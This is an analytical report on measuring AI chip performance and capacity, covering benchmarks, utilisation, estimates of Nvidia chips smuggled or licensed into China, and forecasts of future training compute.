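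Chips in a cluster also wait for each other's results. In a 2025 round of the speed test MLPerf Training, NVIDIA trained a model in 18.8 minutes with 2,560 Blackwell GPUs and in 10 minutes with 5,120. Doubling the number of chips made training 1.88 times as fast, so each chip did about 6% less useful work per minute.

Good software fills much of this waiting time with calculation. If a model runs more slowly than the hardware should allow, Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises users to do more work on the software, such as dividing the model differently among the chips.

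Failures also reduce the time a cluster spends training. In 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. It still achieved more than 90% effective training time because it had automated nearly all restarts.

### Utilisation of a training run

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives

utilisation = operations the model requires ÷ (number of chips × peak performance × seconds).

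Training a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model processes. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because its developer published the necessary figures. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, according to MLCommons (2026). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours, using Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak rates as the H100:

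- required: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- possible at the 16-bit peak: 2.66 million × 3,600 × 990 trillion = 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Utilisation was therefore about 35% relative to the chip's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and relative to the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only 17%. DeepSeek later published values of 39–44% relative to the 16-bit peak. These are higher partly because they include operations that the factor of 6 leaves out.

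Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model achieved 38–43% of the chips' data-sheet peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Its total of 30.8 million GPU-hours for that model implies a lower average of about 35%, probably because the total includes interruptions and other lost time. A forecaster estimating how much computation a cluster can do in three months needs the lower figure. Developers of the largest recent models rarely publish either figure.

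### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, a benchmark organised by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies submit the results. The score is a time, so readers also need prices to compare value for money.

The November 2026 round of MLPerf Training had seven tests, and only Nvidia's chips completed all of them. Google used up to 8,192 TPUs, while AMD's largest entry had 128 chips. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* finds only one test that allowed a clean three-way comparison of chips. It also reports that better software alone raised AMD's results by about 20% and Nvidia's by 20–85%, depending on the model.

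Such gains from software can be as large as those from a new chip. The table compares gains per GPU in MLPerf, all reported by Nvidia, with gains in dense peak rates. "Fastest format" means 8 bits for Hopper and 4 bits for the later chips.

| Change of chip | Gain in MLPerf | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | Fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to Blackwell | 3× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 5.1× |
| GB200 to GB300 | up to 1.6× | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.5× |
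| GB300 to Rubin | 1.4–2× | 1.6× | 3.5× | 2.3× |

Rubin did not reach its data-sheet gain of 3.5-fold at 8 bits in any of the seven tests. Its largest gain was 1.9-fold, for DeepSeek-V3, which NVIDIA (2026) trained to the target quality in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs, compared with 8.03 minutes on the same number of GB300s. The gain was only 1.4-fold for a recommendation system and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score.

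These early results may understate what Rubin can do. Nvidia had already tuned its software for the GB300, and its later runs on Rubin with newer software were faster on three tests, although MLCommons has not verified those runs. Blackwell improved in the same way, with performance per GPU rising 42% between two rounds in 2025. In the earlier round, it was therefore only about 2.1 times as fast as Hopper.

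MLPerf measures little about reliability, because a four-minute run will usually finish without a hardware failure, while a three-month run has to survive hundreds of them.

### Tests of serving users

A language model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the user's text, which it can do for many tokens at once, so the chip's peak rate usually sets the limit. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, so memory bandwidth sets the limit. The chip caches intermediate results for all the earlier text to avoid processing that text again.

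A chip can serve many requests each time it reads the model's parameters. This raises total output but slows the response to each user, so a throughput figure is of little use without the speed per user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from MLPerf Endpoints, a new MLCommons test of serving. With 5 simultaneous requests, a Rubin system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests it produced 48,929, about 60 times as many, but each user received only 32 per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

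SemiAnalysis runs **InferenceX** continuously because serving software changes too fast for occasional tests. *About InferenceX* also criticises tests in which vendors submit software built specially for them. InferenceX first used requests of fixed length. In August 2026, it added AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that the median request in their tests of one model had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. They plot throughput per dollar of total cost against speed per user, and also consider output per megawatt.

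SemiAnalysis mostly uses publicly available settings, but engineers from Nvidia and AMD help improve them, and the results can change quickly. AMD's MI355X served one model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026). This 19-fold increase came from software changes alone. In August, the MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar in one comparison until new optimisations put the B200 ahead.

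Vendors like to quote the largest gain anywhere on these curves. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that a GB300 delivered up to 65 times the throughput of an H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. Ratios become this large near the older chip's highest speed per user, where its throughput approaches zero. The gap is much smaller under other conditions. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 was 12 times better per dollar than the H100 on one model, and that on another even the H200 could compete with the B200 at low loads.

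**AgentPerf**, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, also replays coding sessions, but its inputs average only about 27,000 tokens. When it launched in June 2026, its main result was the number of agents a system could serve per megawatt at a guaranteed speed. The company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now describes the main result as total throughput, per megawatt, per chip and per dollar of hourly rent. The power figure covers only the chips and their memory, not networks, other processors or cooling, so a whole site would serve fewer agents per megawatt than the results suggest.

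Artificial Analysis keeps most of its test sessions secret so that vendors can't tune their systems to them. Vendors can still tune for this kind of work, but not all had done so by the launch. Nvidia supplied the settings for the B300 and GB300, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and MI355X itself and warned that those two chips might have more room for improvement (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026).

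The best-known result, that a GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200, therefore compares a system tuned by its maker with one that was not. Accounts also conflict on which service level the result applies to. NVIDIA reports it for the strictest level, 180 tokens per second for each agent, while Forkast reports roughly the same ratio for the loosest, 20 tokens per second.

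### The Inference Performance Index

Tests cover only the chips that someone has set up and tuned, so they can't replace operations per second in an estimate of the world's total capacity. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is meant to fill this gap with a model that adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison of operations per second (Li, *Inference Performance Index*, 2026). It estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

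| Comparison | Gain in 8-bit peak | Gain in the index |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB300 | 2.5× | 25× |
| H200 to GB300 | 2.5× | 8× |
| B300 in an 8-GPU server to GB300 in a 72-GPU rack | 1.0× | 1.9× |
| GB300 to Rubin | 3.5× | 2.2× |

The first two rows imply that an H200 has about three times the serving capacity of an H100, although both do the same number of operations per second. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. If a model's parameters take up 50 gigabytes on each chip, the H200 has 91 gigabytes left for the cache and the H100 has only 30, so the H200 can hold three times as much text. It also reads from memory about 1.4 times as fast. Rubin, by contrast, has no more memory than the GB300, and its 2.2-fold gain in serving capacity is close to its 2.4-fold gain in memory bandwidth.

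The third row shows the effect of the links between chips, which let the GPUs in a rack share a large model efficiently. The effect measured on real systems can be even larger. Wing VC reports that, on one model, a B200 produced 941 tokens per second in a server with eight GPUs and 4,130 in a rack with 72.

Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data to compare all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. By this calculation, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1). Computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the gap. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the serving capacity but only 50% of the computing power.

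The interval covers uncertainty about sales and the mix of chips, but not about the index, which doesn't account for differences in software. When Epoch AI checked the index against the large Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate would stay the same if all chips fell short by the same proportion, but older chips often receive less tuning for new models. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips performed poorly on Kimi K3 partly for this reason.

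Epoch AI expects growth in serving capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the stock. The step from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large, and Rubin's gain in the index is much smaller.

### The H20: slow at arithmetic, fast at reading memory

The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its data sheet gives 15% of the H100's operations per second but more memory and a higher memory bandwidth:

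| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Operations per byte at peak | 600 | 74 |

Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in total. To write a token, the chip has to read every parameter from memory, which takes 21 milliseconds on the H100 and 17.5 on the H20. A single user would therefore receive at most 47 tokens per second from the H100 and 57 from the H20. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip.

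The H100's advantage appears when a chip serves many short requests together. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and about 2,100 tokens per second, while the H100 reaches its limit at about 300 requests and 14,000 tokens per second.

The H20 compares better with the H100 on long requests, because memory has to hold the cache as well as the parameters. In Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter version, each token of earlier text takes about 0.16 megabytes at 8 bits. After loading the parameters, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for about 61,000 tokens, and the H20 has 26 gigabytes, enough for about 159,000. AgentX's median request of 88,000 tokens would fit on the H20 but not on the H100. In practice, operators spread large models over several chips, and Quilici and colleagues don't list the H20 among the chips they test, so its advantage is inferred from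 specifications.

The best simple measure of a chip's training performance is still its operations per second in the developer's number format, multiplied by a realistic utilisation. Even at 80% utilisation, an H20 would do less than a third of the work of an H100 at 40%. For serving users, memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips matter at least as much as operations per second. The best evidence for that use is a test with requests of similar length and a similar speed per user.

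Reinforcement learning needs both measures, because the model learns from many attempted solutions that it first has to generate. In Google's November 2026 entry for MLPerf's reinforcement learning test, 640 TPUs generated code and trained the model at the same time. An estimate in H100-equivalents would understate how much a chip like the H20 can contribute to generating solutions, but it describes the chip's weakness in the rest of the run fairly well.

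## Customs records, licences and court cases: chips that reach China

China's AI chips come from Chinese makers, from foreign makers selling with US permission, and from smugglers who break US export controls. Company accounts cover the permitted foreign sales fairly well. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates these sales at about 460,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) through 2025, with almost half of that computing power coming from 1.5 million H20s. For smuggled chips, researchers have to use customs records, court cases and press investigations. The two main estimates of the total number of smuggled chips by the end of 2025 have 90% intervals that together span about 190,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

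### How customs records count a server

Suppose a factory in Taiwan ships a server worth $400,000 to Malaysia, and a trader there sends it on to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, because exporters report the country they ship to. China records an import from Taiwan, because importers report the country of origin. Taiwan's and China's records of their trade with each other then differ by $400,000, although both followed their own rules. The difference would be the same whether the server was an AI server that needs a US licence or an ordinary one that doesn't.

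*No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), reports that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The ratio is this high mainly because Taiwan ships so few servers to China directly. It shows that most of the Taiwanese servers that reach China go through other places, but it doesn't show how many of them contain restricted chips.

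Customs codes don't separate AI servers from other machines. Heading 8471 of the international classification covers computers from laptops to AI servers, and heading 8473 covers their parts. The totals can also vary with the source. Tom's Hardware put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $1.87 billion, while TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) put them at $2.40 billion. Both cite Taiwan's trade administration, so one may have used revised data or a different set of codes.

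### The gap between China's and Malaysia's records

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI says this is consistent with about $3 billion of chips being smuggled to China through Malaysia.

Some common reasons for mismatched trade figures are far too small to explain a sixfold difference. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which add a few percent. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted as exports in one year and imports in the next, but this matters little over two years.

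A more serious possibility is that the servers were ordinary machines made in Malaysia, which has a large server industry. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023, and that Super Micro's new plant there, which began shipping in late 2024, can make up to 5,000 racks a month. At full capacity, that plant alone could account for the $3.2 billion gap in a year if its racks were worth $53,000 each. If Malaysian factories sent servers to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, Malaysia would record them as exports to those places, while China would still record Malaysia as their origin. A country's export figures may also omit goods that only pass through a free-trade zone.

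Local demand explains much of the rise in Malaysia's imports. According to TrendForce's import report, which is based on Taiwanese data, Malaysia imported $4.9 billion of GPUs in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, or $11.35 billion in total. The $3.2 billion gap is 28% of that total, and it covers a period eight months longer. Most of the chips that Malaysia bought could therefore have stayed in its fast-growing data centres, even if the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers.

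In that extreme case, the gap would represent about 94,000 H100s at $34,000 per GPU (based on the 2023 price of a complete server) or about 71,000 B200s at $45,000. Those B200s would count as 180,000 H100e. If the importers declared inflated black-market prices, the number of chips would be lower.

Direct evidence from Malaysia covers much smaller amounts. Customs officers there have linked one network to seizures worth over $25 million in at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1% of the trade gap. In another case, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs was found in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. Gigabyte said that it had all the required export permits and that the customer had agreed not to resell to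 restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said his government would cooperate with US requirements, and urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers.

Serial numbers are much stronger evidence than trade statistics, but they only show the route taken by machines that someone has found. That rack has the computing power of about 180 H100s.

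### The argument from value per unit

Nanos and colleagues try to separate AI servers from ordinary ones by dividing trade value by the number of units. For Malaysia and Indonesia, they get an average of $350,000–450,000 per unit, which they consider far too high for ordinary servers. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than the average for servers sent to the United States.

The arithmetic supports the estimate if each unit is one server. If half the units were ordinary servers at $10,000 each, the other half would have to cost $790,000 each to bring the average to $400,000, and they would make up 99% of the total value. A Malaysian seizure of 30 servers in October 2026 also fits the estimate. They were worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).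 But 72 servers seized in June, also with advanced AI chips, were worth only about $180,000 each.

The average price is hard to interpret because a "unit" could be a single server or a complete rack. Malaysian plants also assemble racks, and a rack of 40 ordinary servers at $10,000 each would cost $400,000 too. If shippers began to declare racks instead of single servers, the average would jump even if the type of server stayed the same. More expensive memory also raised the price of ordinary servers in 2026, though hardly enough to explain an average this high. An analyst would need shipment weights, product descriptions or buyers' names to settle the question.

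Nanos and colleagues value the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the late-2026 US price of a B300 server, $96,000–150,000 per GPU, that sum would buy 73,000–115,000 chips, or about 190,000–290,000 H100e. They also write that, according to SemiAnalysis's data, China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If that figure is the power of whole sites, it corresponds to roughly 1.1–1.4 million H100e. They believe the largest share of smuggled chips comes through the United States, not Southeast Asia, but offer the details only to subscribers.

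SemiAnalysis sells the data behind these claims, as it does for its rental prices, and recommends that data to readers in the article. It calls the public trade statistics "infallible" but acknowledges that import and export figures never match exactly and that the customs code includes ordinary servers. The high value per unit is good evidence that AI servers make up much of this trade. The $11 billion figure is less certain, and outsiders can't check the 1.5 gigawatt figure.

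### National shares from import data

Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips end up. It combines them with data on domestic production, because customs records don't include chips made and installed in the same country. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

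These shares are based on where chips are located, not on who owns or uses them. The 72% is therefore a different measure from the 71% of world computing power that five US cloud companies own, since those companies also run data centres abroad. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share.

ChinaTalk's figures give a similar result for China. It estimates that the country had about 460,000 H100e from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese makers. The total of 1.8 million is 9% of the 20 million H100e that companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This is only a partial check, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch AI.

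Smuggling could distort the import-based shares. If an analyst relied on Malaysia's export records, chips that went on to China unrecorded would still count as Malaysian. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power equals about 3% of the world total, so missing all of it would make China's share appear about three percentage points too low.

### From court cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. Its main method starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that allege chips were diverted to China or are missing from where they should be. Known failed attempts don't count. The cases range from six A100s to about 80,000 chips, and two of them dominate the total:

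| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| All other cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Most of these allegations remain unproven in court. US prosecutors accuse people who worked for the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through an intermediary company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, but it also alleges that most of the intermediary's orders were diverted there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived.

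The Megaspeed figure is based on about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs that are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites found about 86,000. The missing chips might be in China, but Megaspeed could also have stored them or installed them at sites Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero. If none of the missing chips went to China and the Supermicro case involved only half the alleged value, the total would fall from 282,000 to about 100,000 H100e.

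Epoch AI then scales the cases up for smuggling that nobody has detected:

smuggled computing power = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate.

It assumes that publicly known cases cover about 25% of all diverted computing power, with a 90% interval of 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. Its median result from this method is 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25%, that corresponds to about 130,000 H100e of known cases, after the discounts for doubtful allegations. With that amount held constant, the detection rate changes the total as follows:

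130,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.3 million H100e, but 130,000 ÷ 0.80 = about 160,000 H100e.

The assumed detection rate alone can therefore change the estimate eightfold. Epoch AI bases the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but no one has measured the rate for AI chips. If investigators find large schemes more easily than small ones, known cases may cover most of the volume even if most smugglers escape notice. But investigations can take years, so many shipments from 2025 may not be public yet.

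Documented shipments add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in documents, and considers it almost certain that the true volume is higher.

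### Counting sellers

Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, and sellers have to be visible enough to attract customers. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips.

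The middle of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips.

Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 raises the count to about 143,000. The full model gives a higher figure because a few very large sellers can raise the total by much more than small sellers can lower it.

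Less was reported about the number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for that year to 20–200. It also allowed for larger sellers between April and July, when the US restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in those months, and that one seller handled about $400 million worth. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

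The estimated number of chips also depends on their price and type. A newspaper's dollar figure may be what the Chinese buyer paid, which can be 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. Dividing that figure by the server maker's price would overstate the number of chips.

### The combined estimate

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of diversion, scaled up | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
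| Sellers × volume | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI combines the methods by repeatedly drawing one random result from each and averaging the two, with more weight on the diversion cases. The combined median is above 615,000, the midpoint of the two methods' medians, even though the diversion cases have the lower median. This is because both methods sometimes produce very large results, and one such result is enough to pull up the average.

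Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors of the two methods are independent. But five cases appear in Epoch AI's evidence for both methods, and some of the Supermicro servers in the indictment may be the ones the Financial Times found on sale in China. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI produced its quarterly figures for 2024 by dividing the annual total in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier. The growth they show during that year therefore comes from this assumption, so readers can't use it to date a rise in smuggling.

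### How independent the estimates are

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025. The comparison below uses the medians as Epoch AI lists them, with 90% intervals in brackets:

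| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years, H100e | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's cumulative estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in H100 equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. It counts about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 as Blackwells. For 2024, it assumes that 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate, where the rest were older A100s.

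ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100e. Epoch AI converts the A100s among them to H100e and puts the estimate at 103,000. This correction would lower ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 H100e to about 415,000.

The agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share much of their method and data. ChinaTalk used the CNAS result for 2024 and built a similar model for 2025. Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and volumes largely from CNAS. All three draw on the same few newspaper investigations. The court cases are the main new evidence, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both use the largest one. When it became public, that case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

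CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is close to CNAS's main estimate, but several sellers may have advertised the same chips, or chips they didn't have. It calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

In ChinaTalk's other check, a colleague estimated China's computing power from what its AI models need and got about 2.8 million H100e, the same as ChinaTalk's total including chips rented abroad. Without any smuggling, that total would be 2.35 million, still well within ChinaTalk's 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the match provides very little evidence about how much computing power was smuggled.

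### The H200: licences are not deliveries

Licence records seem to offer a firmer count than estimates of smuggling, but a licence only allows a sale. The H200 was the most powerful Nvidia chip that US rules allowed Chinese companies to buy in 2026, and the figures for it differ enormously depending on the stage at which someone counts:

| Stage | Period | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from the US government | December 2025–May 2026 | 3.4 million |
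| Approved by the US government | December 2025–May 2026 | 879,000 |
| Delivered | by May 2026 | none |
| Delivered | by mid-July 2026 | "very few" |
| Sold, calculated from revenue | quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 89,000 |
| Reportedly held in Hong Kong | early November 2026 | about 600,000 |

The US government normally keeps export licence records confidential, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the totals for requests and approvals on 19 November 2026. These totals combine the H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The approved total of nearly 879,000 is close to the one million chips that IFP's *When Do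 More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates the rule could permit.

Deliveries started much later than planned. In December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it aimed to ship 40,000–80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May, about ten companies had permission to buy the chip but none had received any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "trivial" number had shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

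Sales then rose. In August, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the next quarter, but it ended up selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Russian news site behind ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, citing Reuters, gives a planned price of about $27,000 per H200. At that price, the calculation is

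$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips.

This is only a rough figure. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the revenue may include other Hopper products, and the price depends on the size of the order.

In early November, two unnamed sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, almost seven times Nvidia's licensed Hopper revenue from China that quarter. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of them must have arrived within four months.

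The figures may differ because Nvidia still owned most of the chips and had no revenue to report yet. Server makers or distributors may also have bought them in another country, in which case Nvidia could have booked the sales there. Or the sources may have overstated the number. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in December 2025, according to ServerNews, so a stockpile of 600,000 is at least physically possible.

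Far fewer chips have crossed into mainland China. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to another source cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. In July, The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Hong Kong keeps its own trade statistics, so chips stored there wouldn't appear in mainland China's import figures.

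Nvidia said its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not say why. The US Commerce Department defended its approvals, citing the security requirements in the January 2026 rule. Nvidia, China's industry ministry and China's economic planning agency did not respond to questions about the stockpile.

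Counting approvals as deliveries would greatly inflate an estimate of China's computing power. An H200 counts as one H100e, so adding the 879,000 approved chips would almost triple ChinaTalk's figure for legal imports, from 460,000 to 1.3 million H100e. Adding the 89,000 chips calculated from revenue would raise it by about a fifth, and some of those may still be in Hong Kong.

Prices also suggest that few licensed chips reached China. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) there at the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. Large licensed deliveries should have pushed that price down, because Nvidia had planned to charge about 15% less than the grey market. But the worldwide price of renting an H200 also rose 160% between January and October, so global scarcity could explain much of the increase.

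## Forecasting models: from chip series to future training compute

Forecasters estimate how much computation a future training run will use by multiplying the number of chips a developer could use by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Their forecasts of the world's total computing power have been fairly accurate so far. Forecasts of single runs are much less certain, because developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on one model. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models had needed less computation than outsiders assumed.

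### From chips to a training run

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations in 100 days, so 100,000 of them perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* makes similar calculations for three generations of training systems:

| System | Chips | Combined peak (operations per second) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
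| Leading models, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Abilene site, 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ (possible) |

The hardware forecast in the last row was good. In late November 2026, Abilene had 1.02 million H100e, equivalent to about 400,000 B200s. But nobody is known to have trained a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released that model in 2025.

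Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, leading developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029), after which longer runs would no longer add to growth. A third of 5-fold growth is, in multiplicative terms, a factor of 1.7 a year, so without it growth would fall to about 2.9-fold a year.

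The slowdown could be larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used for leading training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, almost the same rate as the stock of Nvidia chips, which grows 2.3-fold. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer can increase training compute faster than the chip stock grows only by using its chips more efficiently or by using a larger share of the world's chips in one run.

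### Spending and performance per dollar

Growth in the computing power sold each year has two parts:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 2.5-fold growth for computing power and 1.49-fold for performance per dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.7-fold growth in spending, which matches the roughly 70% annual growth in investment by the largest cloud companies.

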